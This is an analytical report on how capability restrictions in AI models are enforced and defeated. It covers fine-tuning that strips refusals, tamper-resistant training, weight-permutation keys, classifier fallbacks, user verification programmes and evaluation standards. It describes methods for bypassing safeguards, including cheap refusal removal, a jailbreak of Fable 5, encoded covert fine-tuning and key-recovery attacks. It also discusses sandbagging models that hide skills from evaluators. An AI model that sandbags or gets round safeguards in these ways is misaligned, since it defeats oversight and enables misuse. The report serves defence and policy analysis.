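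Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place, but this is partly because access to Claude is more limited. According to Vonk, Claude refused the cover story, and the other two methods weren't possible because Anthropic doesn't let customers write the model's reasoning or change its weights. If someone stole Claude's weights, its refusals might be just as easy to remove.

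Anthropic's own edit took about 2,200 hours of graphics processor time, or roughly $4,400 at about $2 an hour. Afterwards the model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. The $1,200 figure comes from a footnote in which Anthropic estimates that a team that had done this before would need closer to 600 hours. Neither figure includes the cost of running GLM-5.3, which needs data-centre hardware. But only one team has to pay for the edit if it shares the result, and modified versions were online within days of the release.

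The science questions only indirectly test whether the hacking skill survived the edit. If it did, the edited model is a capable hacking tool. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. A US government evaluation that Vonk also cites put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models on cyber tasks. Vonk notes that Anthropic profits from the view that closed models are safer, but the modified versions that other people posted are independent evidence that the refusals are easy to remove.

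GLM-5.3 has no password, so these results are about refusals in general. They probably also apply to a refusal lock, since an attacker who removes the refusals no longer needs the password. An imitation lock has no refusals to remove, so an attacker would have to open it with demonstrations or RL.

### Do other open models hold up better?

GLM-5.3 might simply have had weak safeguards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models with 600 million to eight billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, mostly forms of fine-tuning. For each model and method, an automatic search ran 40 trials to find the most damaging settings.

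They scored each response to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. For example, a model that had scored 50% had to score at least 45% after the attack.

Every model had at least one weakness that brought its harmfulness score above 0.74. The models with seven or eight billion weights and no special protection against tampering reached 0.86 to 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so a company that adapts an open model may unintentionally weaken its restrictions.

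The limit on lost ability makes these results more convincing. Without it, the worst attack on one Qwen model produced a high harmfulness score but cut its knowledge score from 59% to 18%. A model damaged that much will comply with harmful requests but may be unable to give useful help. A high harmfulness score also doesn't mean the answers are correct, because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. The study therefore shows that tampering makes models comply with little loss of general ability, but how dangerous their answers are depends on what each model knows.

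In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, and the version with 8 billion scored 0.83. Qwen models with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 and 0.81.

The training that turns a base model into an assistant didn't reliably protect against tampering either. Qwen assistants were usually somewhat less harmful after tampering than the corresponding base models. Llama assistants were slightly more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers once they stopped refusing.

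### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers use tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make a restriction survive later fine-tuning. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the restriction survives them. Such training normally hides the capability without removing it.

Hossain and colleagues first tested five hardened versions of a Llama model with eight billion weights, using weights published by each method's inventors. One of the five used circuit breaking, which had blocked some edits to the internal activity of password-locked models. TAR had the best worst-case result, lowering the highest harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But it reduced the model's knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format,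 and the rest from wrong answers.

The researchers then applied seven methods to three models themselves. Four methods left the average score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the unprotected model's on the two models for which they report this comparison. TAR reduced that score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The remaining two methods cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, about the level of guessing, but the models still complied with many harmful requests after an attack.

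Some of the methods did help against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and harmful material in only 2% of the data. After the researchers tuned its settings, a method called Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Such methods could be useful to a company that runs a fine-tuning service, because it can limit the number of steps and screen the data. Someone with their own copy of the weights faces no such limits, and under the full attack both tuned methods left every model with a harmfulness score of 0.82 or above.

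Papers that introduce these methods often report that the methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and others, which found that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Inventors have usually tested their methods against too few attacks, or against attacks with poorly chosen settings. Reported results for any new defence therefore warrant caution until other researchers have tested it.

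### A key that rearranges the weights

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to build a lock that is harder to open by fine-tuning than a password lock. Their Tiered Language Model (TLM) puts the authorisation in the arrangement of the weights instead of the prompt.

A developer releases all of a TLM's weights, and anyone who runs them unchanged gets the public version of the model. The secret key is a list of components to swap. When an authorised user swaps them, the same weights form the keyed version, which has the extra capability.

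Each swap exchanges two attention heads or two neurons from different layers. A neuron is a single unit in the part of each layer that processes each position separately. The swapped components contain about 5% of the model's weights.

Nobody can add such a key to a finished model, because moving its components would destroy what it has learned. The developer has to train the public and keyed versions together from the start.

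### How the two stages of training work

In the first stage, both versions learn to predict ordinary public text. For a text *x* and the fragment *y* that comes next, the loss is the usual one for language models, averaged over the training data:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

Call the loss *L*<sub>public</sub> for the public version and *L*<sub>keyed</sub> for the keyed one. The training treats the 5% of weights that move, *M*, differently from the fixed weights, *F*. It follows these two gradients:

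$$g_F = \nabla_F\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{public}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{keyed}}\right), \qquad g_M = \nabla_M L_{\text{keyed}}$$

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Training updates the fixed weights using gradients from both versions equally, but it updates the movable weights using only the keyed version's gradients, so it never adjusts them to suit the public version. The public version therefore has to rely on the fixed weights to predict well, and later changes to the movable weights disturb it less.

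In the second stage, the developer freezes the fixed weights and trains the movable ones on private data, using the keyed version. The movable weights are still present in the public version, where they sit in different places, so changing them could affect its behaviour. The loss therefore has a second term:

$$L_{\text{stage 2}} = L_{\text{keyed, private}} + \beta \sum_{w} p_{\text{before}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(w)}{p_{\text{now}}(w)}$$

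The first term is the keyed version's loss on the private data. The second measures how much the public version's probabilities for each possible next fragment *w* have changed since the end of the first stage, averaged over public text. β sets how strongly training penalises that change.

### What the keyed versions learned

The researchers trained two TLMs on English web text, one with 180 million weights and one with 650 million. They taught each keyed version something private and checked whether the public version learned it too.

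The keyed version of the larger model, trained on four billion fragments of Spanish, steadily got better at predicting Spanish and stayed about as good at English. The public version didn't get better at Spanish or worse at English.

They also trained the larger model's keyed version to follow instructions. Another model judged the answers, and within 500 steps the keyed version's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85%, while the public version's ended at about 15%. These rates add up to roughly 100%, so the judge was probably comparing the two versions with each other. If so, the keyed version became much better than a model with no instruction training, which is a low standard.

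The smaller model had to memorise 400 invented biographies, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. After about 25 passes through them, the keyed version recalled every fact and the public version recalled none.

One model can also have several levels of access. The researchers gave a model with 180 million weights three keys, each covering a different 5% of the weights, and taught it German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. A user at the second level applies the first two keys and can use the model in German and Turkish. The model retained each language after it was trained on the next, and the public version's loss on English changed by less than 0.005.

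### What a TLM costs

Running both versions at every step of the first stage roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. When the researchers ran the keyed version only once every 20 steps, it did nearly as well and added only about 5% to the computation.

The public version also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. With the 5% overhead included, a developer would need around 11% more computing to get an equally good public model (1.05 × 1.06 ≈ 1.11). That seems affordable, although 11% of the budget for a leading model is a lot of money. A developer also can't use the method on a model it has already trained.

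The key is small because it lists positions and contains no weights. El Feghali and colleagues calculate that the key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 266 kilobytes, while an adapter that teaches a similar skill would take up 1.9 gigabytes, about 7,400 times as much. The key's size makes it easy to distribute but also easy to leak. If one authorised user posted it online, it would unlock every downloaded copy of the model.

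### Attacks with fine-tuning and partial keys

The researchers tried three attacks on the model that had memorised the biographies. In the first, the attacker has half of the biographies but no key, and fine-tunes all the weights of the public version on these 200, hoping that the model will start to recall the other 200.

The public version learned the first half within a few passes but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes. On that half, it did no better than a model that had never seen any of the biographies. El Feghali and colleagues contrast this with password-locked models, where training on part of the private data is enough to unlock the rest.

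The contrast is suggestive, but the two tests tried to recover different things. The password experiments mostly recovered general skills such as algebra, where practice on one problem plausibly helps with others. An attacker cannot infer one invented person's salary from another's. A fairer comparison would put the same 400 biographies behind a password, train that model on half of them and see whether it recalled the rest. It might well recall them, because the training could teach it to answer any question about these people without the password.

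In the second attack, the attacker knows part of the key. The researchers tested 100 random subsets of the correct swaps at each level, starting at 5% of the key and increasing in steps of five percentage points. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, and then rose steeply.

This helps a developer who loses part of a key, and it means that attackers can't use recall of the biographies to find the key one swap at a time. But the keyed version also predicts ordinary English well, so an attacker could test each guess on public text, where the loss might fall gradually even while recall stays at zero. The researchers say they did not try a structured search for the swaps.

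In the third attack, the attacker looks for the movable components by examining the sizes of the weights. The second stage of training changes only those components, which leaves a clear trace. A simple detector's F1 score, which combines the share of movable components it found with the share of flagged components that were movable, was about 54%. If 5% of the components are movable, flagging every component would score only about 10%. The attacker would still have to work out which components trade places, and even 20 components can be sorted into pairs in about 650 million ways.

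A huge number of possible keys makes blind guessing impractical, but an attacker might still find a shortcut. Cryptographers trust an encryption method after many outsiders have spent years looking for one without success. The researchers say that they have no proof of security and that stronger attacks could use the trace to narrow the search.

### What small models and harmless tasks can show

These experiments show that one set of weights can hold two working models. Private training can improve one of them while leaving the other almost unchanged. The method worked for a language, a way of responding and a list of facts. The researchers chose these tasks because models of this size can't do anything dangerous enough to test.

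It's much less clear that the method would protect a dangerous capability in a large model. The larger TLM has fewer than 1 billion weights, and the researchers warn that public and keyed versions could interfere with each other differently in a model with 100 billion.

The choice of tasks is a bigger problem, because a key protects only what an attacker can't easily teach the public version. The keyed version learned to follow instructions within 500 steps on a public dataset, and an attacker could probably get similar results by training the public version on the same data. Spanish text is also easy to find. The invented biographies are safe from this kind of attack because they exist nowhere else, but a dangerous capability is usually harder to teach than Spanish and easier than the biographies. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which the public version of a useful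 model would already have. The key would then protect only the remaining part of the capability, which an attacker might be able to teach the model with a modest amount of training.

No attack in the study measured whether some of the private training leaks into the public version. Measuring this would require fine-tuning the public version on a general skill that the keyed version has, and checking whether it learns faster than a model with nothing hidden in it. Faster learning would mean that some of the private training had leaked.

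The first stage of training has to leave out the dangerous material, because the public version learns everything in that stage's data. For example, a developer who wanted to lock away virology would have to filter it out of the pretraining text and add it only in the second stage. So a TLM still requires data filtering.

### Hidden capabilities and absent ones

The table compares these methods by whether the released weights contain the capability, and by how they have fared against fine-tuning.

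| Method | Is the capability in the released weights? | Results against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes, hidden | 64 harmful examples overcame them in a model with 70 billion weights |
| Password lock | Yes, hidden | One demonstration to a few hundred usually opens it |
| Tamper-resistant training | Usually yes, hidden | The best methods withstand several hundred steps when outsiders attack |
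| Tiered Language Model | Yes, hidden in the arrangement | Withstood 100 passes over half of a set of facts, in its designers' own test |
| Data filtering | No, if the filter works | Withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million fragments |
| Withheld module | No, if the released part never learned it | No comparable test |

The figure for data filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which the method's developers tested it themselves. Hossain and colleagues tested only restrictions that work by refusal, so their results don't show whether, under the same standard attacks, filtering would lose as much of its reported strength as tamper-resistant training did.

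Filtering the training data should hold up better than locking the model, because fine-tuning a locked model only has to bring out what it already knows, while someone attacking a filtered model has to find the missing material and teach it. Misuse is still possible, since anyone with enough of the right data can train the knowledge back in.

An attacker could also partly bypass filtering without training the model. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so someone with the right documents, or a search tool that finds them, could get some of the help that filtering was meant to prevent.

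Removing material from the training data probably works better for specialised knowledge than for skills that build on everyday ones. A developer can remove papers about dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but removing everything that helps with hacking would take out much of what a model needs for programming. A developer could at least avoid giving the model extra practice at hacking. Axios describes deliberate practice at finding security flaws as part of GLM-5.3's training. Without it, the model would probably have been worse at hacking, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

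Filtering denies the sensitive capability to everyone. A developer can avoid this by training the capability into a separate module of weights, releasing the rest of the model and giving the module only to authorised users. El Feghali and colleagues mention two designs that could work this way. AdapterSwap stores each subject in its own adapter and controls which adapters a user's request can reach. FlexOlmo builds a model from independently trained parts that a developer can include or leave out.

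Adapters offer no protection if they contain the restriction instead of the capability. Locket's refusal adapters are an example, because anyone with the original weights could run the model without the adapter.

The biography experiment gives a small indication of how well withholding works. Its comparison model had never seen the biographies, much like a released model whose private module stays with the developer. Fine-tuning it on half of them recovered none of the others, as expected, because the model had never learned those facts. For a general skill, it matters more how much training it takes to rebuild the missing module from public data, which the study's attacks don't measure.

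El Feghali and colleagues object that withholding some of the weights undermines the purpose of an open release, and that distributing modules securely becomes impractical as models grow and levels of access multiply. The second objection seems weak for a single module. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, so anyone who can run it can also store a two-gigabyte adapter. Both a key and a module can leak. But an attacker who has only the public release might someday work out a TLM's key from the weights, whereas the release doesn't contain the weights of a withheld module.

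## Where should access to a capability be enforced?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers should enforce access there, in software that identifies the account behind each request. A password or role that the model checks is good enough only when bypassing it would do little harm, as with a paid feature. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it is safest to leave out a dangerous capability, although this also denies it to people who would use it responsibly.

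### What each control stops and costs

The table compares four controls at three levels of access. "Separate models" means that approved users get a model with the capability and everyone else gets one without it.

| What the person can do | Credential in the prompt | Identity checks and filters outside the model | Separate models | Capability left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts | Stops casual requests, but not a leaked password or many jailbreaks | Stops most requests, unless someone fools the filter or misuses an approved account | Stops everyone who can't reach the stronger model | Stops requests that rely on what the model knows, but not those that supply the missing documents |
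| Use a fine-tuning service | Stops little, since a few examples can open the lock | Helps if the provider also screens the training and filters the trained model's answers | Limits people to what they can teach the weaker model | Limits people to what they can teach the model |
| Hold the weights | Stops almost nothing | Stops nothing, because no provider stands in between | Works while the stronger model's weights stay private | Holds up best, but enough of the right data can restore the capability |
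| **Cost to legitimate users** | Keeping a secret, and sometimes damage to the model's other skills | Paperwork, monitoring and wrongly blocked requests | A weaker model for anyone without approval | Nobody gets the capability |

With a filter outside the model, an attacker who persuades the model to help still has to get the request and the answer past a second system. The provider can also replace the filter without retraining the model. But the capability is still in the weights, so the filter offers no protection if someone steals the weights.

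Separate models give stronger protection against prompts, provided that the weaker model is actually less capable, such as an older or smaller model. A copy of the strong model trained to do badly doesn't give this stronger protection, because it is an imitation lock.

### One model under two sets of rules

Anthropic combines these controls in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

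Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they block high-risk security work, such as writing exploits, and most biology research tasks. An older model then answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that most Claude applications switch automatically, while API customers have to set up the fallback themselves.

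This arrangement combines a filter with separate models. When a request triggers the filter, a weaker model answers it as well as it can, so rewording the request to that model can't elicit skills that only Fable has. In its system card for the first versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers caught the tasks and passed them on. Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development.

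The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly on work that doesn't trigger them. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The safeguards mainly hinder people whose legitimate work looks dangerous, and Anthropic has been trying to reduce this problem. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but it measured both the blocks and the robustness itself.

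### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Anthropic at first took a different approach to another sensitive area, help with developing frontier language models. The blogger thezvi quotes the original plan in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When the safeguards detected such work, they would make the model less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or attaching a small set of extra weights. Claude would still answer helpfully in other respects. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

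To the user, this would have looked much like an imitation lock, and an outside evaluator might have underestimated how well Fable could do AI research.

Anthropic soon reversed the decision, and flagged requests now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. For a commercial service, a visible refusal or fallback seems clearly better than a hidden one. It helps attackers somewhat by showing which requests the filter catches, but it also lets legitimate users seek approval or use another tool, and it keeps evaluators from mistaking a restriction for a lack of skill.

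### Why filters block so much harmless work

A filter that rarely misses a harmful request will usually block many harmless ones, because harmless requests are much more common. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

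Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this range of requests a "safety margin". A request that a jailbreak gets slightly past the filter may still fall within the margin and do no harm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The system card for Fable 5.1 says that some harmless and borderline uses would still trigger the filters, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch, as the company continued to work on their accuracy.

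Events in June 2026 tested this approach. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

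The bypass shows that people can get past outside filters too. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. By that account, the researchers had reached only behaviour in the safety margin, not the skills that set Mythos apart. The government took the matter more seriously. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

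Part of the disagreement is that there is no standard way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Using these criteria would also improve studies of capability locks, some of which counted any answer without a refusal as a success.

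### Checking the user instead of the prompt

Providers can apply less strict filters to users they have already vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers approved users three levels of access to Mythos and other recent models, with different safeguards at each.

| Tier | Examples of the work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
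| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

No tier removes every restriction. For example, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at all three tiers. Approved users may also still run into mistaken blocks.

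The credential here is the account. An administrator assigns access to a role or workspace, so users can't change their tier by typing a claim into the prompt. Locket, the research system that adds refusals based on what a customer has paid for, also relies on accounts, but its refusals come from the model.

Account credentials can leak just as passwords can, and much of the programme addresses that risk. Organisations seeking Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key stops working within days, unlike a locked model's password. From December 15, 2026, they will have to stop using long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks on staff.

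An approved person can still misuse their access. The provider has to catch this by monitoring use, so Anthropic requires members of the programme to let it retain their data, with some exceptions. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations of its policies. Everyone who uses Fable also accepts 30 days of data retention by default, because some misuse is visible only as a pattern across many requests.

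### Who loses out under identity checks

Verification has drawbacks even for people who pass. An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company called Persona holds these records on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic says it can look at them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images to its own systems.

Some people will not get access. An earlier version of the programme's page, from October 2026, lists the reasons Anthropic uses to refuse an organisation or decide its tier. They include that Anthropic cannot confirm who the organisation is, that someone could compel it to hand over its access, and that its work mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A capable security team may therefore be refused because of where it operates. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, however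 skilled they are.

Small testing firms have a harder time getting Red Team Access than large ones. A firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These conditions make it harder to get access through a fake company, but they also exclude some honest new firms.

Developers can also give people the results of a capability without letting them direct it. Customers of Claude Enterprise can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws, even if they have not joined the verification programme. Similarly, approved security firms can apply to Anthropic to use the model in security work for clients, as long as the firm's own staff review the results and the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. This probably prevents most misuse by clients,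 but it limits them to the uses the product's designers thought of.

### OpenAI's programmes for vetted users

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was also shifting its emphasis from restricting what its models could do to checking who could use their most sensitive capabilities. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Individuals verify their identity on a website and companies apply through a representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

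The programme uses two of the controls in the table above. For its general model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI reduces classifier refusals for verified defenders but still restricts requests that could cause real harm. It also offers separate security models to a smaller group. The latest is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher sets.

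Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber was at first available only to a small number of approved customers because of concern about its use in attacks. According to *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), in the software directory TrustList, the conditions for access include membership of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's highest access programme for cybersecurity, and further approval for this model. Each request must also include the label "daybreak_red".

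Anyone can read that label in a public directory, even though it looks like a password. It would give no protection if the model did the checking. Presumably OpenAI's servers compare it with the permissions on the customer's account, in which case publishing it does no harm.

If OpenAI gives the extra security training only to a separate model, a jailbreak of the general model can't bring out what that training added. But OpenAI then has to train, test and secure another model. It would also still need filters on the general model, because general models gain hacking skills as they get better at programming.

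### What fine-tuning services add to the risk

Fine-tuning services let customers use the attack that has worked best against password locks. They also make it cheap to weaken trained refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which removed most of its refusals for less than $0.20.

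Inspecting the training data is much less useful for protecting a capability lock than for catching openly harmful examples. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it screened customers' data with its moderation system and a second check that used GPT-4. This should catch ten such examples. But harmless examples, such as ordinary science questions, can restore other locked skills too, and a moderator would find nothing wrong with them.

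Customers can also disguise harmful data. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-4 a code, then trained it on harmful requests and answers written in that code. The trained model followed harmful instructions 99% of the time when they were written in code, so the code was in effect a password that the customer had chosen and the provider didn't know. Ordinary safety tests missed this because the model still refused harmful instructions in plain English.

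Providers therefore need to check the trained model as well as the data. One useful test would measure every customer's model on the restricted tasks, without the outside filters, and compare its score with the score before training. The provider then only has to decide whether the new score is too high for that customer. This test would miss a skill that appears only in a secret code, so the provider should also keep filtering answers after training and treat text it can't read as suspicious.

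Limiting the number of training steps can also help, especially if the model has had tamper-resistant training. The simplest precaution is to offer fine-tuning only on models that lack the restricted capability, and to require an identity check before customers can train stronger ones. Until they pass, legitimate customers would have to adapt a weaker model, which may be a serious loss for a hospital or laboratory with specialised data.

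### Why a prompted test can't show that a skill is absent

A poor score on a prompted test doesn't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a few training examples can restore a withheld skill.

How a developer should test a model for a capability depends on how the model will be released. If users will only be able to prompt it, its score under strong prompting is a reasonable guide to what most of them could get from it, though someone may still find a better prompt. If the developer will offer fine-tuning, the test has to include fine-tuning. If the developer will publish the weights, the test should estimate what a skilled attacker could do with plenty of time, data and computing power.

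Evaluators also have to test the safeguards separately from the capability. Anthropic's published results for Mythos 5.2 and for Opus 5.5 "without safeguards" measure what those models can do in security work, while a test of Fable measures how well its filters keep users from reaching that capability. Evaluators could infer very little from a low Fable score about what someone could do with stolen weights. Anthropic has promised the US government expanded early access to both its models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.

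### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing its weights

OpenAI faced the hardest of these cases in August 2025, when it was preparing to release the weights of gpt-oss. Its researchers acted as attackers and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, an approach that OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls malicious fine-tuning.

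OpenAI trained the biology version with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, in an environment where the model could browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, the same kind of hacking exercise as in the auditing game. The gpt-oss model card also describes a stage that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, after which it almost never refused.

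The researchers compared the resulting models with open and closed ones on tests of dangerous capabilities. The maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In both areas, OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety framework requires special safeguards. Gpt-oss may have slightly raised the biological capabilities available from open models, but it did not advance them substantially. These findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

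The argument for releasing gpt-oss is that it would stay below OpenAI's danger level even after hostile training, and that withholding it would achieve little because attackers already had models that were about as good.

The first part is only as strong as the simulated attack. OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than almost any attacker, so its estimate is far more informative than a prompted test. But the weights stay public, and later attackers can use better training methods and tools, as well as data that didn't exist in 2025. Reinforcement learning can also miss a skill that the model never shows during training. There is no evidence that gpt-oss had such a skill, but training on some expert demonstrations first would be a sensible check for any model that might.

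The second part depends on what other developers have released, so the answer changes over time. It could also justify a long series of releases that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last but together add a lot of danger. A developer could guard against this by setting a fixed limit as well as comparing its model with the best open one. OpenAI did both by using o3 and its "High" level, although it set that level itself and judged its own model against it.

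### What safety frameworks ask of evaluators

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, should use state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate serious risks. They should match what realistic misusers could do, using methods such as fine-tuning and better tools, and reduce the chance that a model deceives them by sandbagging.

Companies' frameworks contain similar rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests that come close to eliciting everything the relevant attacker could extract, on a version of the model that rarely refuses. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, evaluators were to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, test models without the safety training that might hide a capability, and consider what an attacker could gain by fine-tuning.

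The auditing game showed that removing a model's refusals may leave an imitation lock in place, so a sandbagging model could satisfy a rule that only prohibits refusals. The European code is better on this point because it mentions sandbagging directly, but its term "state-of-the-art" leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgment.

An evaluator could make the standard more concrete by testing the method on a copy of the model trained to hide a known skill. One team would train the copy, and another would try to recover the skill with the same methods and budget as in the real evaluation. If the second team recovered only half of the skill, evaluators should treat a low score on the real model with caution. Even full recovery would only meet a minimum requirement.

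Outside evaluators who can only prompt a model for a few days can't do any of this. The developer can help by training the model on the evaluators' examples and letting them test the trained model without filters. A report based on prompts alone should present its scores as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Should developers publish the weights?

The best argument for open release is that people can use and study a model without anyone's permission. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep its patients' records there. A security researcher whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns down can still work with one. Nearly all the experiments on password locks used open models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, because researchers needed the weights to build the locks and examine how they worked. Without open models, far fewer people could have found out how weak these locks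 are.

Open models also protect users from losing access suddenly, because nobody can suspend a model that runs on their own machines. The export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, for more than two weeks.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model to fix it. In the same episode, when someone found a bypass, Anthropic could withdraw the model, train a new filter and restore access with the filter in place. Zhipu AI lost this option when it published the weights of GLM-5.3. For a model with dangerous skills, losing that option seems much worse than the inconvenience of a suspension.

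However, one company may not be able to keep a capability scarce by keeping its weights private. Chinese developers have embraced open weights, and researchers say this is narrowing the gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If a rival publishes an equally capable model, withholding one's own weights mostly inconveniences legitimate users. But the rival may take months to catch up, and defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.

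These arguments favour deciding separately for each model and capability. Open release is easy to justify for a model that stays well below a dangerous level even after hostile fine-tuning. Otherwise, the developer can first offer vetted users hosted access, then publish the weights once defences have improved or similar models are already available.
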